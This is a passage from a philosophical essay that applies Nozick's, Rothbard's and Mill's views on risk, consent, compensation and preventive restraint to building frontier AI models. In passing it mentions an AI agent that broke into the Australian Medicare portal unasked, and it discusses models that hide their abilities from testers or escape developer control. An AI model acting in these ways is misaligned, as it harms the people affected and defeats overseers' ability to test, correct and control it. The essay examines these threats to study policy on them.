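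Nozick also set aside cases in which consent is missing because the other person refused it. A company cannot ask everyone for consent, but some people have already publicly objected to the risk, and the difficulty of contacting everyone else does not justify ignoring their objections.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks the passengers whether to jump a drawbridge that has begun to open. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. By contrast, Häggström observed just before OpenAI released GPT-5 that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked few or none of the people whose lives the release might put at risk.

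Häggström nevertheless doubts that the medical idea of informed consent can be extended to large engineering projects. If every person had a veto, the technological progress that has made societies rich would stop. Yet the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it would be wrong to use the term "informed consent" without such a veto, because individuals could not opt out. Häggström would accept collective consent through elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it well. He says neither condition holds at present.

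A follower of Nozick cannot accept this solution. Nozick denied that anyone gains a right to do something because 51 percent, or 85 percent, of other people agree. If a company may not expose a woman to a lethal risk without her consent, her neighbours' votes do not give it permission to do so.

Nozick had only a partial answer to Häggström's worry about vetoes. Most projects, such as dams and railways, endanger few people, cause little fear and leave institutions in place to pay compensation, so his reasons for a ban apply to them far less strongly. But Rabinowitz argued that Nozick's principles give individuals more power than Nozick intended. Under them, any one person could forbid any act that exposed her to a risk of death and made her afraid, as long as she compensated those whom the ban disadvantaged. Rabinowitz called this untenable, though he expected people to use the power rarely,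 because enforcing a ban takes effort and others might retaliate with bans of their own.

The threat of retaliation would do little to protect an AI developer, because if its engineers responded by forbidding an objector to drive, they would probably have to compensate her by paying for her taxis.

### Which developers could be stopped

Nozick's rules apply to one person's act at a time. Rabinowitz showed that this has odd results, using the example of a man who owns a group of factories whose combined risk frightens the neighbours. They are allowed to order him to reduce the risk or close. If he then sells each factory to a different buyer, the neighbours face the same danger but can no longer stop it, because no single factory is frightening enough to forbid.

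AI companies could do the same by dividing a dangerous programme among separate firms. Nozick insisted that no person or group is entitled to pick who may continue. The firms could agree to ration the risk among themselves, but each would do best by staying out while the others held back. To solve this, Rabinowitz proposed enforceable public rules made by people chosen through democratic procedures. Many libertarians would consider that a large concession. They would not have to make it if each firm's share of the risk already matched the thousand-chamber roulette, as it would if ten firms split a 1% risk equally.

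Rabinowitz quotes another rule of Nozick's that bears directly on AI. If someone knows that an act would violate another person's rights unless some condition held, he may not do it until he has confirmed, from the best possible position for finding out, that the condition holds. Nozick used the rule against people who punish suspected criminals without a reliable way of establishing their guilt.

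By the same reasoning, a developer who knows that a very capable model might kill people unless it has the right goals would first have to establish that it has them. Häggström also puts the burden of proof on the developer, and argues that present safety tests cannot meet it. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter, and a model capable of deceiving its testers could hide what it can do. He draws a parallel with the first nuclear test, in 1945. Physicists had studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and judged it very unlikely, but their report ended by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". The test went ahead anyway, though under Nozick's rule it should have been delayed unless the physicists already knew enough to rule the danger out.

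### The driver, the roulette player and the manufacturer

A ban on a risky act restricts some people who would never have hurt anyone. An epileptic might drive all his life without an accident, and he loses a great deal if he has to stop driving in a society built around cars. Nozick thought that the people who become safer should compensate him.

He called this the principle of compensation. People who forbid merely risky acts to make themselves safer must compensate anyone the ban disadvantages. A disadvantage, in his sense, is a loss that leaves someone worse off than is normal in their society. The payment must remove the disadvantage but need not restore everything the person had before. If taxis would cost the epileptic $6,000 a year and a car would have cost him $4,000, the people who forbid him to drive owe him $2,000.

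In Nozick's view, a woman who stops a man from playing Russian roulette on her owes him no compensation. Residents who stop a manufacturer from using an efficient but very dangerous process also owe him nothing, even though his profits fall, because he can still earn a living by safer methods. Nozick allowed that compensation might be due in extraordinary cases, such as if the process were the manufacturer's only possible livelihood, or if playing Russian roulette with a 100,000-chamber gun were the only thing a man could ever enjoy.

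| Who faces the ban | What they lose | What they can still do | Compensation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epileptic driver | Ordinary use of a car | Take taxis, at extra cost | Yes, for the extra cost |
| Roulette player | One form of entertainment | Enjoy himself in other ways | No |
| Manufacturer | The most profitable process | Use safer profitable processes | No |
| Frontier developer | Training more capable models | Sell existing models and other software | Almost certainly not |

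The AI developer most resembles the manufacturer. Its engineers can write other software, and its investors can put their money elsewhere. An engineer whose salary drops from $1,000,000 to $200,000 loses a lot but still earns far more than most people, so the principle gives her no claim to compensation.

Rabinowitz found it strange that wealth should make this difference. He imagined poor people who use charitable donations to open a factory with the same dangerous process. Their neighbours would have to lift them out of poverty or put up with the danger until the factory had done so, but could close a rich man's factory without compensating him. By the same logic, a wealthy AI company would get no compensation, while penniless programmers training an equally dangerous model might have a claim to it. Few such programmers could afford to train a frontier model, so the problem may count against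 the theory more than it matters in practice.

How much the protected people owe also depends on how poor they are. Nozick said that a community too poor to pay full compensation need only pay until its members are about as badly off as the people they restrain. Rabinowitz inferred that very poor people could close a factory without paying anything. A large share of the world's population is much poorer than the average AI engineer, so even if developers had a claim to compensation, many of the people at risk would owe them nothing.

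If anyone did have to pay, the money would be hard to collect. Nozick rejected the principle that people who benefit from a cooperative scheme must contribute to it, which rules out simply taxing everyone the ban makes safer. Rabinowitz described the resulting free-rider problem. If the compensation comes to m dollars and n people benefit, each might gladly pay m/n dollars for the protection but does better still by letting the others pay. When n is the world's population, almost everyone can expect to be protected without contributing. Nozick also left it unclear what people owe if they gain more than safety from a ban, as a rival company would if it supported one partly to win customers.

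### Whether AI work has become normal

Nozick's first version of the principle covered only important activities that almost everyone does. A developer might reply that using AI is now such an activity, since people use it to write, study and do their jobs. On this view, a ban would be more like forbidding the epileptic to drive than forbidding the manufacturer to use its process.

Whether a banned activity is one that most people do depends on how one describes it, as Nozick realised. Roulette is one way of "having fun" and the dangerous process is one way of "earning a living", and most people have fun and earn a living. Training a frontier model is likewise one way of writing software. Nozick avoided this problem by changing the principle to depend on whether the ban leaves someone worse off than people normally are. Hardly anyone trains frontier models, so an engineer forbidden to do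 so is in the same position as nearly everyone else.

Users have a better case for compensation. If a government withdrew models already in use, a blind man who relied on one to read his post might have a claim much like the epileptic's. A ban on training more capable models would not take away the one he uses. Comparing users' circumstances with the normal situation could become harder over time, because Nozick never explained what the normal situation is. Rabinowitz asked whether it means average well-being and whether it changes when many poor people move into a society. One could also ask whether it would rise as workers came to depend on each new model.

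Even if AI work did count as normal, the state could still forbid it as long as the developer was compensated, just as the epileptic is compensated but may not drive.

### Whether the benefits could pay for the risk

Developers' stronger reply is that the people at risk also stand to gain. AI might bring them new medicines and cheaper goods, and Nozick allowed compensation in kind as well as in money. If the benefits leave each person no worse off on balance, they seem to satisfy his definition of full compensation.

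The benefits needed are smaller than one might expect. Take a woman with forty years left to live and an extinction risk of p. If AI does not kill her, it gives her something worth g extra years of life. She breaks even when

g = 40p ÷ (1 − p)

At a risk of 0.1%, g is about two weeks; at 1%, about five months; and at 10%, nearly four and a half years. Each figure is roughly a twentieth of what Sobel's twenty-to-one ratio would require. Someone optimistic about medical research could believe that AI will achieve these figures.

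AI might also protect people from other disasters. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2% chance of extinction partly for this reason. Aaronson calls the highest risk a person would accept their "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because the risks accumulate. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the total chance of extinction would exceed 50% after 35 releases.

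The calculation also leaves out differences between people. A healthy child with eighty years to live needs twice as large a benefit as the woman with forty, and a man who wants nothing from AI may get no benefit at all. For someone who believes in side constraints, a cancer patient's gain cannot make up for the child's loss. The developer would have to show that everyone it endangers is left no worse off. Future benefits would reach people only if the disaster did not happen first.

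A developer also may not decide for others that they have received enough compensation. Nozick imagined someone who throws books into people's houses and then demands payment. Even if the books are worth the money and the recipients have nothing better to spend it on, they never agreed to buy them. The parallel is imperfect because the developer is not seizing money, but it does choose both the benefit and the risk that people must accept in return. If it only has to leave them no worse off, it can also keep all the remaining gains, which was Nozick's complaint about the company that paid $2,000 for something worth $10,000 to it. The prospect of longer lives might well persuade many people to accept the risk, but the developer would still lack permission from those who would refuse.

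### A conditional right to forbid

Nozick anticipated an objection to forbidding an act and then compensating those affected by the ban. The objection is that people should not have to pay if they have a right to forbid the act, and should not forbid it if they have no such right. He answered that people might have a right to forbid an act only if they compensate those affected.

He then had to explain why people should not bargain with the epileptic, or with a developer, as they would over any other service. He reasoned that someone who pays another person not to endanger her ends up no better off than if that person had never existed. He called such an exchange unproductive and compared it to paying off a blackmailer or a protection racket. A person who gives up a dangerous activity may therefore be compensated for the disadvantage of giving it up, but may not charge whatever others would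 pay to be safe. Without this limit, a company could profit by planning to train a lethal model and then selling its promise not to.

Critics such as the philosophers Robert Holmes and Jeffrey Paul were unconvinced by Nozick's principle of compensation. Paul argued that if a risky act violates rights, stopping it is legitimate defence and nobody owes the violator anything. If it does not, stopping it by force is itself a wrong that deserves punishment. Nozick defended the principle by citing two weighty considerations that conflict: dangerous people may be restrained, yet any one of them might never harm anybody. He regarded compensation for disadvantages as their resultant, like the combined effect of two forces in physics. Rabinowitz replied that Nozick had given no argument for the principle. The comparison with physics does not supply one, because the resultant of two forces depends on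 how strong each is, and Nozick never said how to measure the strength of the two considerations.

The dispute matters much less to an AI developer than to the epileptic, who might lose compensation for his taxi fares. If Paul is right and the risk violates rights, others may stop the developer without compensating it. If Nozick is right, they may do the same, because the ban would not disadvantage the developer. The objection protects the developer only if creating the risk neither violates nor threatens anyone's rights, which contradicts premise 2.

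## Stopping a dangerous process before harm is done

A company that releases a dangerous AI model has usually spent years raising money, buying chips, running small experiments and training the model. Even if other people have a right to forbid the release, they may have no right to forbid the earlier steps. Intervening early makes people safer, but it also restricts companies that might never have endangered anyone. Nozick considered a similar problem about when one country may attack another first.

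### The countdown and the arms build-up

Under the usual doctrine, as Nozick described it, country X may attack country Y first if Y is about to attack, or if Y has announced that it will attack once its forces are ready and expects them to be ready soon. X may not attack merely because Y is getting stronger and might well start a war later.

Nozick showed that a higher probability of war in the first two cases cannot fully explain this. Suppose neutral experts put the chance that Y will attack within ten years at 5%. Suppose instead that Y's laboratories have built a "superdevice" that has a 5% chance of conquering X and will otherwise do nothing. Y is committed to using it within a week, and the countdown has begun. X may attack in self-defence, or may order Y to dismantle the device within two days. Nozick thought X could defend itself even if Y were spinning a roulette wheel with only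 a 0.025 chance of inflicting the damage of war. Yet X may not attack a country that is merely arming, even if the chance of war is the same.

Once Y has used the superdevice, whether it conquers X depends only on chance, whereas a country that builds up its army must still decide to attack before anyone suffers. Nozick concluded that people may forbid an act that creates a high enough chance of harm without any further decision by the agent, but not a process that leads to harm only if the agent later decides to do wrong, even if the process makes that decision more likely.

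He needed this further-decision test to defend his account of how a state could arise. In that account, a dominant protection firm may forbid outsiders to punish its customers by unreliable methods, because those methods are risky. Without the test, the same reasoning could also let the firm forbid people to join a rival, since the rival might attack one day. The test rules out that ban because joining a firm harms nobody unless the firm later decides to do wrong.

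### Three versions of the test

Nozick stated the principle in three versions, which differ in how early other people may step in:

1. They may forbid wrong decisions and actions based on them, as well as dangerous acts that need no further wrong decision.
2. They may forbid only the last wrong decision needed to produce the harm.
3. They may forbid only the passing of the last clear point at which someone could reverse that decision.

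Suppose a man decides in January to poison his neighbour, buys the poison in February and puts it in her tea in March. Under the first version, others may stop him in February, because he is already acting on a wrong decision. Under the second, they have to wait until he decides to put the poison in the cup. Under the third, they have to wait until he is about to lose his last chance to take the cup away. If he had bought the same poison to kill rats, nobody would have been permitted to stop the purchase under any version.

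Nozick called the first version the weakest because it restricts bans the least. He did not choose among the three versions, since even the first was enough to protect people who join a rival firm. He also gave no theory of why a further decision matters so much, so a libertarian who extends the test to AI relies largely on intuitions about cases.

Nozick first stated a broader principle, which also covers decisions by other people. Under it, nobody may forbid an act that would be harmless without a further major decision to do wrong, unless the act is a planned prelude to the wrong. He noticed that this would protect someone who publishes the plans of banks' alarm systems, since the banks lose nothing unless a robber uses them. The clearest candidates for a ban would be acts whose only purpose is to help wrongdoers, though he suspected one could always imagine an eccentric with an innocent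 reason. He left the question open because his own cases involved later decisions by the same person or group.

### Restraining people for what they may do

Nozick used "preventive restraint" to mean any restriction meant to reduce the risk that the restricted people will violate others' rights. His examples include gun control, compulsory weekly visits to an official, and locking someone up because they are unusually likely to commit a crime. He excluded laws against publishing the plans of bank alarm systems, presumably because the publisher is not the person who would rob the bank.

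Nozick could not condemn all preventive restraint merely because it comes before any harm. States that forbid people to take justice into their own hands also act to prevent harm, and some of the people they stop would have punished only the guilty. But under the further-decision test, others may not restrain someone in advance if the feared crime depends on a choice that person has not yet made, which gives a reason to condemn most preventive restraint. Nozick allowed a possible exception for people whom one could view "merely as mechanisms now set into operation", and he wondered whether it extended to people incapable of deciding against doing wrong.

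Nozick held that the principle of compensation would apply even where preventive restraint was legitimate. For detention, he thought this might require a fenced resort with hotels and recreation, attractive enough that some people would choose to live there. He used the example to show supporters of preventive detention what they would have to pay for, not to propose such places, and he concluded that there was little room, if any, for legitimate preventive restraint.

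### Models that might escape control

Nozick wrote about countries, protection firms and suspected criminals, so any application to AI extends his test beyond the cases he discussed.

Releasing a model that might escape its developer's control resembles using the superdevice, because once the model is running, people could die without the developer making another wrong decision. The agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal did so although nobody had asked it to. If the chance of disaster is high enough to violate rights, others may forbid the release under all three versions, though under the third they must wait until the company is about to pass the last point at which it could recall the model. The company's daily choice to keep its servers running does not exempt it from the test, since Nozick allowed in a footnote that a dangerous process may need people to reaffirm old decisions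 without needing any significant new ones.

Training is harder to classify. If the model could escape during training or internal testing, starting the training run is already the dangerous act. If it could do harm only after release, the company must still decide whether to release it, and training looks more like an arms build-up.

But companies usually train models in order to release them, and others may forbid an act that is planned as a step toward a wrong. A company that intends to release its model regardless of the safety test results resembles the country that has announced it will attack when ready, so others may stop it during training. A company that sincerely intends to release its model only if it is safe has not planned any wrong, so others must leave it alone unless it changes its mind. Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these intentions a company has.

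The third version is especially hard to apply to training. The superdevice has a countdown, so X knows when Y's last chance to cancel will come, but perhaps nobody knows at what stage of a training run a model first becomes able to copy itself elsewhere or hide what it can do. If the last clear point at which the company can safely stop is before the run begins, the third version allows others to step in at least as early as the second does.

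### Models that others might misuse

If a terrorist might use a model to design a virus, the harm depends on the terrorist's decision. Releasing the model is like publishing the plans for an alarm system, but the developer has a better defence because a capable model has many more honest uses. Under Nozick's broad statement, nobody may forbid the release.

Nozick was less willing than Rothbard to excuse people who contribute to someone else's crime, such as a man who urges on a mob. He thought that views like Rothbard's assume a fixed amount of responsibility for each crime, which the direct culprit uses up. But if two people commit a murder together, each may receive the full sentence that a lone murderer would get. Responsibility, he wrote, "is not a bucket in which less remains when some is apportioned out". He was discussing people who try to get others to do wrong. A company selling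 a general-purpose model does not do this, but his argument would apply to a company that marketed its model to criminals.

Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, gives a reason to doubt where the broad statement draws the line. He argues that advancing technology lets one person do more damage at less cost, until anyone can cheaply destroy the species. He predicts that everyone would then be dead the next day, because at least one of eight billion people would think destroying the species was a good idea. Publishing a model that gave everyone this power would be far deadlier than using a superdevice with a 5% chance of success. Yet under the broad statement nobody could forbid publishing it, because every death would depend on a stranger's decision.

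A libertarian who finds this absurd could count only the decisions that the developer itself has yet to make. This narrower reading fits Nozick's summary of his principle, which refers to wrong decisions "the agent has not made (yet)". But it would also let the state ban locksmiths' manuals and chemistry textbooks if misuse became likely enough.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, anyone can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take the weights back. If the danger is misuse, this is like publishing the plans of an alarm system, because harm requires someone else's wrong decision, which protects the publisher. If the danger is loss of control, it is more like selling cars with faulty brakes. The buyer's decision to drive is innocent, so it does not protect the seller. Therefore, if an ordinary user could start a disaster simply by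 running a published model, others may forbid its publication.

### Chips and early research

A company that buys chips is like the country that is arming. It can use the chips to forecast the weather or train harmless models, and the purchase by itself endangers no one. Under every version of the test, others may not forbid the purchase unless the company has already decided to do something wrong with the chips, even if everyone expects the purchase to make a dangerous training run more likely. The same is true of most early research.

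The test would exclude some measures much milder than a ban. Nozick counted weekly visits to an official as preventive restraint, so a law requiring chip buyers to report their plans would seem to count too. Such a law is wrong under his principle if the danger depends on a decision the buyers have not yet made. He did say that the public could easily compensate people for minor requirements, but only where it was entitled to impose them.

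People who fear the purchases could still pay companies not to make them. Nozick pointed out that the public can keep a total danger below some threshold without restraining everyone who contributes to it. It could pay only as many contributors as necessary, which would give them a reason to undercut one another's price. Such competition might be weak with only a handful of frontier developers.

### Whether an AI system's decisions count

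A developer might argue that even if a model escaped its control, harm would depend on a further wrong decision, because the model, not the company, would decide to attack people.

This argument fails if the model is not a responsible agent. The model is then a mechanism that the developer has set in operation, and its "decisions" matter no more than the spin of Nozick's roulette wheel. Others may forbid the release, and they may switch the model off without violating any of its rights.

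If the model is a responsible agent, the developer looks more like a mother whose grown son commits a murder. Nobody would have had the right to forbid her to have a child because he might become a murderer. On the broad statement, others would have no right to forbid the model's release, or to restrain the model until it had decided to do wrong. By then it might be more powerful than they were.

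This defence would undermine the developer's claim to the model. Someone who believes in self-ownership has reason to think that a responsible agent owns itself, in which case the developer may not own the model, sell access to it or make it work without its consent. The defence also fails if only the developer's own future decisions count, because the developer has nothing left to decide after the release. And unlike a mother, who does not design her son's motives, a developer tries to give its model the motives it wants and may get them wrong.

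A model might also make real decisions and yet be unable to decide against harming people, because its training gave it goals that require harm. Nozick raised the possibility that such agents count as mechanisms, but only as a question. If they do, others may restrain the model in advance. If a developer could show that training had fixed its model firmly against harming anyone, it would not need to argue about agency, because the release would not be dangerous.

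### Rothbard's overt act

Rothbard would make people wait longer before using force. He requires a threat to be "palpable, immediate, and direct". A victim may therefore resist a robber who pulls out a gun and asks for a wallet, because that threat is equivalent to an attack, but a man may not shoot a stranger across the street for giving him an angry look. In the Mises Daily extract on self-defence, Rothbard adds that owning a weapon is never a crime, and that in unclear cases people must "bend over backwards" to let others carry on. Whoever uses defensive force must prove that the aggression "has really begun".

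By this standard, a company may buy chips, train a model and publish its weights. Apparently it may also release a model that might escape, since a chance of future harm is not an overt act against anyone. Once an AI agent starts breaking into a computer, the computer's owner may repel it. The standard works well enough for a small intrusion like the Medicare breach, whose victims could still respond.

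Rothbard feared that any looser rule would excuse tyranny. Under such a rule, he argued, the state could force everyone to take vitamins on the grounds that too few vitamins make people irritable and irritable people commit more crimes. Mises Daily's *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, also an extract from *The Ethics of Liberty*, uses the same argument against Nozick. Once the state may use force against merely risky conduct, Rothbard wrote, "the sky is then the limit". To discredit preventive restraint altogether, he asked why the state should not lock up all black teenage boys, whom he described as the group most likely to commit crimes, and compensate them with healthy food and playgrounds.

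The example does not refute the further-decision test, because a teenager's future crime depends on a choice he has not yet made. Nozick's principle therefore forbids the detention. It also forbids banning alcohol to prevent crimes that drinkers have not yet chosen to commit. So Nozick has the stopping point that Rothbard said he lacked. Rothbard's worry is more serious for the exception about mechanisms, because officials could claim that certain people cannot help committing crimes. He mentions a real proposal to identify future criminals at school and lock them away for treatment. The exception threatens human liberty much less if officials may apply it only to software.

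In the same Mises Daily extract, Rothbard also argues that most risks can't be measured, because probabilities are measurable only when very similar random events happen many times, as in lotteries and roulette. This weakens the comparison between AI and the superdevice, since Nozick stipulated the device's chance of success. But a risk that nobody can measure may still be large. Letting a developer go ahead because the risk is unmeasurable has the same effect as assuming that it is zero.

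Rothbard's test needs judgement too. *The Limits of Armchair Theorizing* (Kinsella, 2006) includes a correspondent's question about how "immediate, credible and serious" a threat must be before libertarian law may punish it. The parts of Rothbard's formula can also conflict. A bomb with a ten-year timer beneath someone's house is a palpable and direct threat, but it is not immediate. Few people would make the homeowner wait until the timer had almost run out before disarming the bomb. The further-decision test more sensibly allows the homeowner to disarm it now, because the bomber has no further decision to make.

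### When the last chance comes early

Requiring a threat to be immediate before force is allowed usually puts a potential victim at little risk. While an attack is still distant, she can leave, call for help or talk the attacker out of it, so she does not yet need force. The requirement becomes dangerous when the last chance to act comes before the threat is visible.

Waiting for an overt threat protects people only if outsiders can see that a disaster is near while someone can still prevent it. A robber shows his gun before he fires it, so there is time to stop him. But if an AI system hid its abilities until it had copied itself beyond its developer's reach, outsiders would see the danger only after it was too late to prevent the disaster. Huemer fears the same problem with existential risks in general.

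Libertarians have reason to distrust this argument, because people use it to support wars. Another Mises Daily article describes hawks who warn that if the United States waits for a direct threat from groups such as ISIS, "it may be too late". The article replies that Rothbard did not ignore threats but disagreed with hawks about the nature of the threats. A country that waits too long to fight terrorists may suffer terribly, but it can usually still respond, whereas nobody could correct the mistake after extinction.

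Nozick considered a version of the argument. Group A complains that if it does nothing while group B strengthens its protection firm, A may be unable to enforce its rights when B later does wrong. Nozick answered that it is "not absurd" to hold that A may not interfere if B's early steps involve no commitment to a later wrong and B has good, non-aggressive reasons for them.

This defence is modest, since a view that is not absurd can still be mistaken. Nozick recognised that A might lose the power to enforce its rights by waiting, but he did not discuss a case in which waiting could kill everyone, including the members of B.

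Where the danger is that a model will escape, Nozick's test lets others act when the company is about to start a dangerous training run or release, which may be long before any harm looks imminent. But that is too late if nobody can enforce a ban at that stage. A company that already had enough chips might begin a run in secret, so the sale of the chips would have been the last realistic chance to stop it. By Nozick's reasoning, others must still allow the sale. Since the sale itself violates no one's rights, anyone who rejects this conclusion has to argue that rights may be overridden to prevent a catastrophe.

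Waiting is even harder to defend when the danger is misuse. If a terrorist working at home makes the last wrong decision before the harm, officials may be unable to catch it without watching everybody. Huemer considers three responses: strict controls on the most dangerous technologies, defensive technologies, and constant monitoring of everyone, including government officials. He fears that the first two will fail because nobody can foresee every danger and because attack is usually cheaper than defence. He recalls that during the Cold War, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets that if they built a missile shield, the United States would build more missiles. A libertarian who rules out early controls on technology may therefore end up with mass surveillance, which most libertarians would like even less.

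A dispute over imminence reached the US Congress in October 2026, when Anthropic was circulating a draft AI safety bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Hashim objected in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the draft arguably makes it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that Anthropic agreed to rewrite part of the bill after safety advocates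 protested.

The government's power to stop an AI release would depend heavily on how a court read "imminent". If a risk is imminent whenever the dangerous act is about to happen, the government could block a release planned for next week that had a 2.5% chance of causing disaster, just as X may act against the roulette wheel. If the deaths must also be near, the government would have to allow the same release when any deaths would probably come years later.

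## Mill's harm principle and unlikely disasters

People who reject natural rights can still want strict limits on the state. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use power over competent adults against their will only to prevent harm to others. This rule, known as the harm principle, applies to the pressure of public opinion as well as to law, and it rules out compelling people for their own good.

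For Mill, harm to others is necessary to justify coercion, but not sufficient. He noted that someone who wins a place in an overcrowded profession gains from other people's disappointment. He thought society should leave the winner alone unless he used fraud, treachery or force, because people in general do better when they can compete. Likewise, an AI company that puts translators out of work has harmed them without giving the state a good reason to stop it. As The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* explains, Mill weighs the costs and benefits of interfering only after someone has shown that the conduct affects other people's interests.

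### Liberty without natural rights

Mill defended freedom because he thought it served people's permanent interests, and he declined to argue from "abstract right, as a thing independent of utility". A utilitarian therefore counts the benefits of AI directly, and a cure for one person can outweigh a risk to another. The number of people in danger also counts, so Mill would have thought a risk to everyone far worse than the same risk to one person.

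Libertarians still use Mill because his conclusions often match theirs. "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign," he wrote, which sounds much like self-ownership. Libertarians who defend firm rights because they produce good results can also accept his reasons. But Mill also let society compel people to testify in court, share in the common defence and save a life when this is obviously their duty, while believers in self-ownership reject the duty to rescue.

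Mill's readers have disagreed about these duties. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* describes two interpretations. On one, society may interfere only with conduct that causes or risks causing harm. On the other, it may interfere with any conduct if doing so prevents harm. The article argues that Mill did not confine interference to the immediate cause of a harm. In an 1868 letter, for example, he called for stronger efforts against people who receive stolen goods, because habitual thieves could not exist without these receivers. If the article is right, a follower of Mill could consider restricting the sale of AI chips, even though Nozick's further-decision test protects such sales.

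Mill also gave companies less protection than many libertarians would like. He regarded trade as "a social act" that falls within society's jurisdiction, and he defended free trade because it produces cheap and good products. He thought restrictions on production were wrong only when they failed to achieve their purpose. When he objected to bans on particular goods, he did so on behalf of the buyers. An AI company that appealed to Mill would therefore have to argue that a safety rule would not work or would cost too much, not just that it violated the company's liberty.

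### The bridge, the poison and the mob

In Mill's best-known example of danger, a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back, since he does not want to fall into the river. But if he might get across safely, others may warn him but not stop him. Mill reasoned that only the man can judge whether his motive for crossing justifies the risk.

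The example is about a risk to the man himself, so it does not show that people may impose uncertain dangers on others. If anything, it counts against AI developers, because a developer who accepts a 1% risk of extinction for the sake of new medicines decides for eight billion people whether the benefit justifies the risk. Mill would leave that decision to each of them, and he protected shared ventures only when everyone affected had given free and undeceived consent.

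The sale of poisons raises the problem of misuse. Mill thought the state should ban poison if only murderers wanted it. Since poisons also have useful purposes, he looked for rules that would hinder murderers without burdening other buyers. He accepted warning labels, because any buyer would want to know that a substance is poisonous. He rejected a rule requiring every buyer to have a doctor's certificate, because it would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to get. He preferred a register in which the seller recorded the buyer's name and address, the time of sale, the quantity and the stated purpose.

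A register like the one Mill proposed for poison sales, but covering customers who use the most capable AI models or buy large numbers of chips, would burden honest users very little, although Nozick's further-decision test seems to forbid it. But Mill's register deters murderers by making them easier to catch afterwards. An AI register would therefore help much less against a terrorist who intended to kill everyone, including himself, than against one who hoped to kill a thousand people and escape.

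Mill's third example shows that the same act can be more dangerous in some circumstances than in others. According to *On Liberty*, a newspaper may print the opinion that corn-dealers starve the poor, but society may punish someone who says it to an excited mob outside a corn-dealer's house. Newspaper readers have time to think and to hear replies. By analogy, a scientist may publish general research on how viruses spread but may not explain it to people who are preparing an attack. A company that publishes a model's weights falls between the two, because it is not addressing people who are preparing an attack but cannot withdraw the model if someone later plans one.

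Mill agreed that officials, or even private citizens, may stop someone who is evidently preparing a crime. But he thought governments were far more likely to abuse the power to prevent crimes than the power to punish them, because almost any legitimate freedom makes some crime easier. For example, a government could truthfully say that chemistry lessons, private conversations or general-purpose computers make some crimes easier.

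### What makes a risk definite

Mill wrote that conduct leaves "the province of liberty" whenever it causes "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage" to an individual or to the public. A sceptic could argue that the risk from AI is not "definite", because there is no record of past extinctions from which to calculate the odds, and experts' estimates vary widely.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that decision theorists speak of "risk" only when they can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, and of "uncertainty" when they know the outcomes but have no precise probabilities. If Mill had meant "risk" in this technical sense, society could rarely restrict a new technology before it had hurt many people. Regulators often ignored dangers such as asbestos, the encyclopedia's example, because scientists had not proved the causal link,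 and the proof often came too late to prevent severe damage.

Mill's contrast between definite risks and "merely contingent" injuries suggests a different reading, in which a risk is definite when one can say who might be hurt and how, even if nobody knows the odds. Someone who points a revolver at a stranger without knowing how many bullets it holds has created a definite risk in this sense. Mill was discussing drunkenness and other vices, where contingent injuries include harms such as the loss to society when a man drinks and becomes less useful. Such a man breaks no specific duty to the public and perceptibly hurts no "assignable individual" except himself.

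By this standard, it is easy to say who is at risk from AI, since everyone is, but harder to say how they would die. The Medicare breach is some evidence that control can fail, but an account of extinction also has to explain how a system would gain the power to kill people and why nobody could stop it. An objector who can describe each step and give evidence for it has a much stronger case that the risk is definite than one who says only that something might go wrong. Mill did not say how complete the description must be, and in his later remark about what can justify interference, he wrote only of a "probability of damage".

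### Feinberg's rule

The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg made Mill's principle usable by legislators. In *Harm to Others*, the first volume of *The moral limits of the criminal law*, Feinberg (1984) held that the graver a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be before the state may forbid the conduct that threatens it. The value of the conduct weighs against forbidding it, so society may reasonably tolerate a danger from ambulances that it would not tolerate from street racing.

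Ferzan's *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point* (2013) reviews a book by Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch that sets out the standard analysis in Feinberg's tradition. A legislator first considers how grave and likely the harm is, then weighs this against the conduct's social value and the intrusion on people's choices. Finally, the legislator checks that the ban would not infringe rights such as privacy and free expression. A law requiring everyone to submit to constant surveillance could fail this last check even if it prevented a great deal of harm.

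Feinberg's approach differs from the fixed threshold of expected harm that Nozick considered and rejected, because Feinberg gave no number above which the state may act. Harcourt (1999), in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, quotes him as saying that a legislator must rely on "his own fallible judgment rather than spurious formulas". Simester and von Hirsch complain that liberty then becomes one factor among others, and that the legislator has no guidance on how much weight to give it.

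Feinberg meant his theory for criminal prohibitions. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* notes that he thought punishment differed from taxation in kind as well as degree, because punishment condemns people. A state that taxed developers for creating risk would therefore need a different justification from one that jailed them.

### A chemical plant and a 1% risk of extinction

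A hypothetical chemical plant has 10,000 neighbours and a 1 in 1,000 chance, over its working life, of an explosion that would kill 100 of them. The comparison case is AI development that carries a 1% risk of killing everyone.

| | Chemical plant | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Deaths if it happens | 100 | 8 billion |
| Deaths on average | 0.1 | 80 million |
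| Risk to each person exposed | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |

If the plant makes fertiliser that many farms need, a legislator following Feinberg would probably allow it and require good safety valves. AI development is worse than the plant in every row of the table. The disaster it could cause is graver and more likely, so the case for forbidding it is much stronger unless its value is enormous.

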